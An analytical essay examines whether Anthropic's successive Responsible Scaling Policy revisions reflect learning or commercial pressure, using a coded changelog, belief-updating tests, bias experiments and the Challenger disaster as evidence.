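Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests for dangerous abilities every three months. In 2024 one round finished three days late. When Anthropic published version 2.0 of the policy that October, it disclosed the delay and three other ways it had fallen short. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | Its response |
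|---|---|---|
| A round of tests finished three days late | Staff used the time to draw better performance out of the model | It extended the interval to six months |
| Tests of autonomy differed from the ones the policy named | The new tests measured the same ability better, and the policy was unclear about whether swapping them required a revision | It clarified the wording |
| Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer | The risk of having badly underestimated the model was low | It began tracking such gaps |
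| Tests in one area were not designed to show that a model would stay below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale | Existing methods could not predict this with confidence | It asked for informal estimates instead |

Anthropic dealt with the gap between rule and practice by changing the rule in all four cases except the third, where it relied on changing the practice.

A three-day delay doesn't justify doubling the interval, since a one-week grace period would have covered it. A better reason, given in the changelog, is that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over careful ones. Suppose hurried tests catch half of all dangerous abilities and careful ones catch 80%. The longer interval would then catch more of them, but later, because an ability that appears at a random moment would wait an average of 3 months for the next round instead of 1.5.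 Anthropic limited the harm from waiting by still requiring a new round whenever effective computing power increases fourfold.

However, Anthropic could have had frequent *and* careful tests if it had put more people on them. The tests were rushed only given the staff it had assigned, so the lesson was partly about money. (Skilled testers may also have been hard to hire in 2024, in which case money alone would not have solved the problem quickly.)

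Another change in version 2.0 looks more like learning about risk. The first policy had required stricter safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive without human help. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint that only prompts further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said the threshold had been a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now believed such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not need ASL-3 protection. This is a claim about danger, but the changelog contains no evidence for it. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the whole update as "more flexible and nuanced", which could fit either a corrected mistake or a concession to pressure.

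### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

The February 2026 revision went much further. It dropped both the implied promise to pause and the safety levels that had set out in advance what more capable models would need. Security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers became a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI also notes that the revision removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

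Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the channel through which staff can report violations. It added a public roadmap of safety goals, a new risk category for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and a risk report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that pose significantly more risk than the public ones. GovAI's comparison finds no reduction in the safeguards already in place, although Anthropic weakened its commitment to stronger ones later.

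One of the deletions in version 3.0 was a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Under the old policy, if a model crossed it, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own to an acceptable level. On 10 February, two weeks before the deletion, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like.

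Anthropic had already done much of what the deleted rule would have required, though a suspicious reader could say that the company removed it just before it would have applied. ASL-3 security had been in place since May 2025, and on 10 February Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion therefore saved the company little work at the time. It mattered more for later models, for which Anthropic no longer had to argue that the risk was acceptable.

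### What Anthropic had learned, and when

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0, and none was that the danger had turned out to be smaller. If the company loosened its policy because of something it learned, the lesson was about how the policy worked. Each reason also contains some information about cost.

| Reason | What it implies about risk | What it implies about cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds proved ambiguous | Tests cannot show whether the risk is high or low | Unclear evidence won't persuade others to hold back, so Anthropic would do so alone |
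| The political climate turned against regulation | Other companies' models will remain loosely controlled | Rivals are free to carry on during a pause |
| One company cannot meet the higher requirements | Little directly, although a safeguard nobody can build prevents no harm | Complying would mean stopping, perhaps for years |

The second and third reasons were not new in February 2026. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which said that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said staff had been able to see drafts much like the final text for at least three months. Most of the content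 therefore predates the Pentagon's ultimatum.

Karnofsky described the revision as primarily "learning from design flaws". His main complaint was that the old policy's goals were based on what would make the risk low, without regard to what the company could achieve. Some goals turned out to be both ambitious and feasible. Because the policy required strong protection against jailbreaks, researchers prioritized better filters, and teams with other priorities helped install them. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy, though he isn't sure it was worth all the effort.

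The security goal worked less well, partly because staff disagreed about what it was. Some thought ASL-3 had to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the model's weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others aimed lower, and he thinks the company probably met that lower standard even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard. Karnofsky's account suggests a reason beyond the official ones, which is that stopping these insiders may not have been feasible. This makes the burden of complying a more plausible part of the explanation.

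The next level was a bigger problem because Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the required security in that time without pausing or slowing down almost as much. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

Karnofsky says he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He wants this because he thinks burdensome rules with modest benefits distract safety staff and provoke a backlash, not because he values the business for its own sake. On this view, a rule is badly designed if it is too burdensome for what it achieves, and finding out how burdensome it is counts as learning. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether he was learning or responding to pressure.

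A more useful question is whether the flaw would exist without competitors. The limit on outgoing data might be a poor use of effort even for a company with no rivals, if ordinary security work would prevent more harm. On the promise to pause, though, Karnofsky wrote that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. In his account, the promise was therefore a mistake because of competition, and Anthropic had learned that the competition would continue.

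### Critics and a mixed verdict

Critics dispute whether this counts as learning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, though he thinks admitting this in advance is better than breaking them silently later. He quotes a Wall Street Journal headline that Anthropic had dialled back its commitments, which the newspaper attributed to competitive pressure. He calls this an oversimplification that "doesn't seem wrong". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied to TIME that the company had made a U-turn and said that stopping its training of models wouldn't help anyone.

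Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Thomas partly concedes the point. He says much of the original text, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He says this showed poor judgement, including his own.

Karnofsky's views make it harder to explain the end of the pause promise as a result of learning. He never saw a large voluntary pause as a main goal of such policies, and he does not believe that any leading AI company would stop for long because of a policy like this. If he already believed this in 2023, the decision to give up the promise did not reflect anything he had since learned about pauses. He says he was surprised by how rigidly people interpreted the policy and how hard it became to change. Other employees seem to have meant the promise literally, and they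 may have changed their minds. So if Anthropic learned something, different employees may have learned different things.

GovAI began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive after studying it. It argues that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the competitor clause to escape it, or drop it openly. GovAI prefers the third, because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. But it warns that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. GovAI thinks whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

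Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. It is too early to tell whether this pause will be long and costly enough to meet his test.

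### Pressure to find that a model is safe

Karnofsky also gives evidence about how the old policy affected the company's judgement. Everyone involved knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could be extremely damaging, because the policy would then require Anthropic to stop or slow down alone. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

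This testimony deserves some weight because it comes from an insider and casts doubt on the company's earlier assessments. But it also supports the revision he was defending, since version 3.0 removes the consequence that caused the pressure. An outsider should probably believe that the pressure existed but be less sure of his conclusion that it did no harm, because that is hard for anyone in his position to judge.

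This kind of pressure can have the most influence when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic calls biology an example of a "zone of ambiguity", and the long laboratory trial it supported did not resolve the ambiguity.

Anthropic did not name the trial, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) fits the description. It was published six days before version 3.0, although Karnofsky was still calling the results forthcoming on the day of the revision. The study randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters. For eight weeks, both groups used a harmless virus to work on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

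Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference on this measure. But the researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling all five, the researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

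Tests on a computer gave a much clearer result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Answering questions about biology is easier than growing cells, so the two findings are compatible, but they suggest very different levels of danger. Neither establishes how dangerous the models Anthropic had by February 2026 were. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and as Anthropic points out, more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

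Under the earlier model, a company could cite this same trial for keeping a safeguard or for dropping it. Suppose that the chance of a successful biological attack without AI is 4%, and assume, crudely, that AI multiplies this chance by the same factor as the chance of success in the laboratory. At a factor of 1.42, AI adds 1.68 percentage points. If the safeguard is worth 500 times the added chance, as before, it is worth 8.4, just above its cost of 8. At a factor of 2.62 it is worth 32.4, and at a factor of 1 or less it is worth nothing.

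### When the estimate of risk depends on the cost

In the original model, p (the estimated chance of harm) and c (the cost of complying) could change at the same time but did not affect each other. Pressure on judgement links them. One simple way to write this is

p = q − b × c

Here q is the estimate the staff would reach if complying cost nothing, and b is how much each unit of cost lowers the estimate. If b is zero, this is the original model.

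Let q be 2.8% and b be 0.1 percentage points. When complying costs 8, the staff put the chance of harm at 2%, which makes the requirement worth 10, so the company keeps it. When a rival's launch raises the cost to 9.5, the staff's estimate falls to 1.85%, which makes the requirement worth only 9.25, so the company drops it. If the estimate had stayed at 2%, the requirement would still have been worth 10, and the company would have kept it.

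No new evidence about the risk arrived. But an outsider who obtained the company's private estimates would see that p had fallen and that the higher cost alone would not have brought about the change, and would wrongly conclude that new evidence had been needed. Manski's remedy of measuring beliefs separately therefore doesn't fully work here, because the cost has already influenced the beliefs. Proof that everyone at the company was sincere wouldn't help either.

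This can happen without wishful thinking. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models. Whenever it flags a model, the staff run it again and accept the result only if the model is flagged twice. They accept a reassuring result the first time. If the two runs are independent, they now catch 64% of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.8). Each repeat is good scientific practice and reduces false alarms, but rechecking only the alarms biases the results toward finding models safe.

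Some inferences become stronger when pressure affects a company's beliefs. If the cost of complying rises and the company still publishes a *higher* estimate of the risk, the new evidence must have been strong enough to outweigh the pressure to lower it. If the cost falls and the company drops the rule anyway, that pressure can't explain the decision, because a lower cost should have raised the estimate.

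### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Experiments suggest that b is often above zero, even when people try to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of participants negotiate a lawsuit based on a real case, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same documents. Before negotiating, each participant privately guessed what the judge had awarded, and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000.

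When participants knew which side they were on before they read the documents, the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,600 more than the driver's side on average, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they found out only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Most of the bias therefore seems to arise while people take in the evidence, and AI company staff always know which side they are on before they see test results.

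In follow-up experiments, having participants list the weaknesses of their own case reduced failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. But warning them about the bias did not bring the two sides' guesses closer together, so Karnofsky's awareness of the pressure is not much evidence that he and his colleagues resisted it.

Experts are also susceptible. In a 2013 study, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous offenders were. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. Although both groups scored the same files, those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The difference was larger on the scale that required more subjective judgement, which is a bad sign for thresholds that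 Anthropic says it can't assess without such judgement.

People also avoid finding out inconvenient facts. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, 74% of participants chose $5 each for themselves and a stranger over $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger. In another version, participants had to press a button to see how their choice would affect the stranger. Pressing it was free, but 44% did not, and when the hidden amounts were the same as before, only 38% chose the equal split. A company can likewise keep its risk estimate low by not running a test that might raise it.

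These experiments are limited as evidence about AI companies, because most participants had little at stake and no reputation to protect, and nobody reviewed their reasoning. Anthropic's risk reports go through separate internal reviewers, and in 2026 the company gave METR extensive private data on the speed of its research. Many of its staff joined because they believe AI is dangerous, which may bias them the other way, toward seeing danger in the results. Critics who have predicted for years that the policy would fail also have reasons to read each revision as proof. The experiments show that interests shift judgement on average, but they can't show how far those interests shifted any particular assessment.

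### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known case of an organisation getting used to a warning sign. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. The joints were designed on the assumption that the gas would not damage the rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They investigated, tested deliberately damaged rings and concluded that the seal would hold even with more damage than they had found. When later flights brought more damage, they usually found reasons to accept that too.

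On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger in temperatures below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Challenger broke apart the next morning, 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, gave an example of the reasoning that led to it. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. Because rings in tests had failed only when cut through a full radius, officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

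The commission also found that people had looked at the evidence selectively. Temperature seemed to make little difference among the flights with damaged rings, but including the undamaged flights clearly showed that damage was more common at lower temperatures. Rings were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had followed their own procedures and gradually come to regard the damage as normal, rather than managers knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule. She called this the "normalization of deviance". Pressure to fly more often helped shape what seemed reasonable. In the model's terms, the cost of delay had lowered the estimate of risk over several years.

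Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that this blames culture too much and power too little. The evening before the launch, engineers saw the danger and their managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. On this reading, the people who understood the risk best had not lowered their estimate of it, but those in charge gave more weight to avoiding a delay.

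Both accounts may be right about different stages. Years of accepting damage made the engineers' late objection look weak, and the managers then had the authority to dismiss it. An outsider could tell the two apart only from records of who disagreed and when. A public inquiry obtained these records for NASA. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report violations and the board receives quarterly updates on them, but the public might never learn of an objection that the company rejected.

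The comparison with AI is imperfect. NASA was a government agency whose pressures came from its schedule and budget. Its engineers could inspect the damaged rings after a flight, while an AI company may never learn how close a model came to causing a disaster. People also study Challenger because it ended badly. Engineers often find unexpected wear, investigate it and correctly conclude that it is harmless, but those cases get little attention. Revising a standard after harmless experience can therefore be either a mistake or a way for an organisation to learn.

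### Whether lighter consequences make assessments more honest

If Karnofsky is right that heavy consequences discouraged Anthropic from declaring that its models had crossed a threshold, the company should declare this more readily now that version 3.0 has removed those consequences. In November 2026 it did declare that it had met the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the old policy, meeting the corresponding threshold would have required security that Karnofsky thought the company could not build without stopping or drastically slowing down.

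This supports his argument only weakly, because AI research was also speeding up, which made the company more likely to cross the threshold whatever its incentives. In August, with the lighter consequences already in force, Anthropic had still placed itself just below the threshold. According to Zinner, METR thought the public version of that report understated the acceleration. But METR also found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the ambiguity was real, not just convenient for Anthropic's staff.

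Lighter consequences also protect people less when the company crosses a threshold. Independent assessors could reduce the pressure on judgement without this drawback. Anthropic bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request reviews and has had to approve the reviewers. The lawsuit experiment suggests that judgement also depends on when people learn which conclusion is wanted. Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewers start from the company's risk report, which already contains its conclusion.

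## What the direction and timing of revisions can show

Outsiders can see the direction and timing of each revision, but not the company's reasoning. If the company is learning, its estimates of risk should not drift predictably in one direction. Suppose staff put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20% and are about to test it. They think there is a 25% chance of a bad result, which would raise their estimate to 50%. A good result must then lower it to 10%, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. If they expected to end up at 10% whatever the test found, they should say 10% now. Today's estimate therefore equals the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

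### Why counting loosenings can mislead

A naive way to apply this is to assume that a company that is learning will loosen its policy about as often as it tightens it. If nine of its ten revisions are loosenings, that looks suspicious, because ten tosses of a fair coin give at least nine heads or at least nine tails only about 2% of the time.

But the martingale property concerns the average change, not the number of changes in each direction. An estimate of 20% that falls to 12% nine times in ten and rises to 92% once in ten still averages 20%, because nine falls of 8 points balance one rise of 72. Suppose a company has ten rules that each depend on an independent estimate like this, and it loosens a rule when the estimate falls. The chance that it loosens at least nine of them is 74%.

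*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will lose an election if they make a single gaffe. Each day without one makes a win slightly more likely, and a gaffe reduces the chance of winning to zero. An AI company that goes months without an accident may similarly lower its estimate of the risk in many small steps, then raise it sharply after one disaster.

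If this defence of a one-way record is right, the rarer changes, which for Anthropic are the tightenings, should be the larger ones. But Anthropic's largest single change was version 3.0, which ended its promise to pause, and no tightening comes close to it in size. However, a large tightening may just not have happened yet, because an event with a 10% chance at each revision has a 43% chance of not occurring in eight revisions.

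### Other innocent reasons for a one-way record

A company may deliberately make its first policy too strict. For example, its staff might think that testing every five months is enough, but start with three because testing too rarely is the worse mistake. If experience confirms their guess, they will lengthen the interval without having changed their estimate. The loosening should then stop at about five months, and ideally the company would have announced at the start that it expected to relax the rule. Anthropic called one of its original thresholds a stopgap, but it did so in a changelog from October 2024, when it was relaxing that threshold.

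The company may also learn mainly about costs, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds, because its cost estimates should not keep being wrong in the same direction either. If it has underestimated the burden of its last five rules, it should raise its estimate for the sixth. But a single discovery can affect many rules at once. In 2024 Anthropic concluded from its first year under its policy that the policy needed more flexibility, and it loosened several clauses for that reason, so those changes are closer to one lesson than to several.

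Finally, models keep getting stronger. The martingale property applies to estimates that answer a fixed question, but "how dangerous is our best model?" becomes a new question each time the company trains a better one. The estimated danger can therefore rise year after year even if everyone reasons well. This easily explains why a company would tighten its policy repeatedly. It explains repeated loosening only if safeguards are improving faster than the models, or if stronger models make the old rules useless, for example because the models pass every test.

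### A test that takes size into account

Augenblick and Rabin propose a test based on the size of each change in belief. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability a person assigns to an outcome. Uncertainty is highest when p is 50%. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

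In the example above, the estimate usually moves from 0.20 to 0.12, a movement of 0.0064, and occasionally from 0.20 to 0.92, a movement of 0.5184. The average movement is 0.0576. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.16 to an average of 0.1024. Someone who keeps changing their mind by large amounts without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to news. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

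The test needs a series of numerical probabilities, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only if the total movement is at least 3. At 0.0576 per revision, that would take about 52 revisions. The test mainly detects beliefs that keep returning towards 50%. Augenblick and Rabin say other tests are better at detecting drift towards one answer, which critics suspect of AI companies.

Anthropic mostly describes its overall risks in words. For example, the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The available numbers for the pace of AI progress estimate a quantity, not a probability. Augenblick and Rabin show that no series of such estimates is suspicious in itself, because the quantity might vary enormously. To test the revisions, an outsider would also need to know how uncertain each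 estimate was. Mowshowitz (2026) reports one suitable figure in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A test would need many such estimates, made at regular intervals.

### Coding Anthropic's changelog

Without published probabilities, an outsider can still classify the changes to the text. The table does this for the changelog in Anthropic's policy, from version 1.0 to version 3.4 of July 2026, the latest on record. It follows these rules:

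- Each change with its own heading or number is one entry, and a version with a single undivided description is also one entry. Edits to style and terminology don't count.
- A loosening lets Anthropic do, or leave undone, something that the old text ruled out. A tightening adds a duty or a limit. A mixed change does both.
- A clarifying change picks one reading of an ambiguous text, or has no clear direction.
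- Anthropic's own description of a change does not decide its code.

The last column gives a second code where a reasonable person could disagree.

| Version | Change | Code | Also arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | "AI Safety Level" now refers to safeguards, not models | Clarifying | Loosening |
| 2.0 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive alone prompts more tests, not stricter safeguards | Loosening | |
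| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tightening | |
| 2.0 | Anthropic must argue that a model is below a threshold, but no longer fixes the tests in advance | Mixed | Loosening |
| 2.0 | Full tests every six months, not three | Loosening | |
| 2.0 | Fewer fixed rules on test methods | Loosening | |
| 2.0 | ASL-3 rules specify results, not particular measures | Mixed | Loosening |
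| 2.0 | ASL-2 security no longer has to stop distillation (copying a model by training on its answers) or scaled attacks | Loosening | Clarifying |
| 2.0 | Different safeguards for internal use and trusted users | Loosening | Clarifying |
| 2.0 | New reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tightening | |
| 2.0 | More internal criticism and outside advice | Tightening | |
| 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tightening | |
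| 2.1 | Anthropic reconsiders every threshold when it upgrades safeguards, but no longer defines the next level's tests early | Mixed | Loosening |
| 2.2 | ASL-3 security excludes more kinds of insider | Loosening | |
| 3.0 | Complete rewrite | Mixed | Loosening |
| 3.1 | "Doubling" refers to overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarifying | Loosening |
| 3.1 | How Anthropic uses staff feedback on risk reports | Clarifying | |
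| 3.1 | Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too | Clarifying | |
| 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightening | |
| 3.3 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed | Loosening |
| 3.3 | When Anthropic reports on single models | Clarifying | |
| 3.4 | Steady overall progress does not meet the threshold for automated research | Clarifying | Loosening |
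| 3.4 | At least 200 employees, not all cleared staff, receive fully unredacted risk reports | Loosening | |
| 3.4 | Risk reports can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Loosening | |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a risk report | Tightening | |
| 3.4 | Several outside reviewers may each read part of a report | Clarifying | Loosening |

There are 8 loosenings, 6 tightenings, 5 mixed changes and 7 clarifications. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 6 would occur 79% of the time, so the count is not evidence of drift in either direction.

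The result, however, depends heavily on how the disputable entries are coded. A critic who codes every arguable mixed or clarifying change as a loosening gets 17 loosenings and 6 tightenings. A split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time if loosenings and tightenings were equally likely. A reader who accepts Anthropic's description of two of the October 2024 changes as clarifications gets 6 of each.

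Even the 3.5% is less impressive than it looks, because it treats the entries as separate decisions. Anthropic published eleven of them together, and several came from the same conclusion about flexibility. Counting whole versions is no better, because only versions 2.2 and 3.2 contain changes in only one direction, and those directions are opposite.

A balanced count doesn't rule out commercial pressure either. If commercial pressure made 70% of the clear changes loosenings, a test of 14 entries at the usual 5% level would detect it only about one time in six. Anthropic also decides what to list. It left the broader competitor clause out of the October 2024 changelog, and it gave the whole of version 3.0 a single entry, so ending the promise to pause counts no more than changing the coverage date of a report.

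The content of the changes is more informative. Of the six changes that tightened the policy, four concern reporting or oversight, and the other two added thresholds that none of Anthropic's models had reached. So none of the six required a new safeguard for a model that Anthropic already had. Six of the eight changes that loosened the policy reduced what the company had to do in testing, security or other safeguards. Commercial pressure would lead to this pattern, since reports are usually cheaper than safeguards.

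But a changelog that mostly shows loosening can also have an innocent explanation. A company must revise its policy before it can do less than the policy requires, but it can do more without revising it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Amodei describes the company's recent voluntary measures as steps it hopes to formalise over time. Such measures don't appear in a changelog, so the changelog makes a company look more inclined to loosen than it is. But the company can also drop them without a changelog entry.

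### The Future of Life Institute's finding

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts."

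Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public policies, research and disclosures. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. These views are more relevant to the grades and the phrase about goalposts than to the finding itself, which anyone can check against the published texts. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy confirms the finding for that company.

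The finding is compatible with the coded changelog, because the reviewers examined the most demanding kind of promise, while the changelog count weights every entry equally. But it is weak evidence about motive. If four companies each had an even chance of strengthening or weakening their promise, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight. The companies also weren't deciding independently, since each could point to the others. And a promise to stop is already close to the strictest one a company can make, so almost any revision would weaken it.

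Google has since moved the other way on security. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the company had raised the security level for three kinds of dangerous capability. The company also began tracking lower levels of ability in misalignment and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, before models reach its red lines. These changes are evidence against a purely one-way drift across the industry, although a company might also tighten its rules in response to bad publicity.

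### How old the evidence was

The timing of a revision can reveal more than its direction. A company that is learning should revise its policy soon after the evidence arrives, allowing for drafting and approval. A company responding to commercial pressure may cite evidence it has had for a long time and act on it only when the rule becomes expensive.

Learning explains version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy well. After Anthropic published version 3.0, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and the company clarified both 37 days later. Learning explains versions 2.2 and 3.0 less well, because most of the reasons Anthropic gave for them were not new.

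A long delay in revising a policy can be innocent if it takes time to persuade colleagues or if the company saves up its changes. Anthropic published a new version of its policy about once a month between February and July 2026, so saving up changes has become a weaker explanation for a year's delay there.

Outsiders may also get the date of the evidence wrong. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it said it was plausible that the speed-up had exceeded that factor. The public learned this from METR's review 83 days after Anthropic published its report. Dating the evidence from the review would make Anthropic look almost three months quicker to respond than it was.

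### Whether the clause stood in the way

We would expect commercial pressure to lead companies to loosen mostly the clauses that would delay their next release, and learning to lead them to also loosen clauses that make no immediate difference.

Suppose that at any time one clause in ten stands in the way of the next release. If a company loosened eight clauses without regard to its launches, there would be only a 0.5% chance that four or more of them stood in the way of a release. But staff read a rule more carefully when they are about to apply it. If this makes them five times as likely to find a fault in it, the chance rises to 31%. So a company that loosens clauses only because it has found faults in them could easily produce a pattern that looks like a response to commercial pressure.

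Five of the eight changes in Anthropic's changelog that loosened its policy eased requirements that the company had recently missed or would soon face. It had missed the old testing interval and one of the old rules on test methods. It changed the rule about insiders eight days before a launch, and two rules about risk reports 37 days before it published the next report. Only the insider rule seems likely to have delayed a release if left unchanged, though it is unclear whether Anthropic's security already met the old standard.

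The date of Anthropic's July 2026 change to its threshold for automated research can mislead, because the change seems to have come just in time but probably made no difference. METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the company reworded it. The new wording mainly excludes cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing, and METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold under the new wording. The company may not have known in July that this would happen, so the outcome is better evidence of the change's effect than of Anthropic's motive.

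### Whether good and bad news had equal effect

A company that is learning should act as quickly on evidence that a rule is too weak as on equally strong evidence that it is too strict. A company under commercial pressure is likely to loosen rules quickly and tighten them slowly. The fairest comparisons are between revisions by the same company at the same time.

According to Anthropic's review of its first year, the company responded to late tests by lengthening the testing interval in its policy. When tests left out basic techniques, it responded only by keeping track of such gaps. The two problems may not have been equally serious, but the company wrote only the less demanding response, the longer interval, into its rules.

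In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic's July revision changed who could read such reports and what dates they covered, but it did not set a stricter standard of evidence. The company did, however, give METR extensive private data for its next review, which someone reading only the changelog would miss. OpenAI likewise tightened its practice within weeks of the July hacking incident without changing its published framework.

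A company may also find out about burdens sooner than dangers. Customers complain the same day if a filter blocks too many harmless requests, but there may be no sign when it lets dangerous ones through. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's filters that it had not noticed earlier, and that led it to take a worse view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A company that responded equally fast to both kinds of news would still loosen its policies sooner than it tightened them, because it learned of the dangers later. A fair measure of its response starts on the day its staff discovered the gap, not the day the gap opened. But the company also decides how hard to look for such gaps, so commercial pressure can delay their discovery.

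## Events that change only the risk information or only the commercial stakes

Most of the events so far changed both what a company knew about a risk and what caution would cost it. A separating event changes only one of these. In the restaurant, it could be a quiet week with one bad temperature reading, or a fully booked week when the thermometer was broken, so nobody learned anything. If the owner revised the check only after one kind of week, the owner and the cook could settle most of their argument.

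In the four-box diagram, a separating event leads to a revision by only one route. The table shows what each explanation predicts. A revision "follows the cost" if the company loosens its policy when caution becomes more expensive and tightens it when caution becomes cheaper.

| | Commercial stakes change | Commercial stakes stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Risk information changes | Learning: a revision that follows the evidence. Pressure: a revision that follows the cost | Learning: a revision that follows the evidence. Pressure: no revision |
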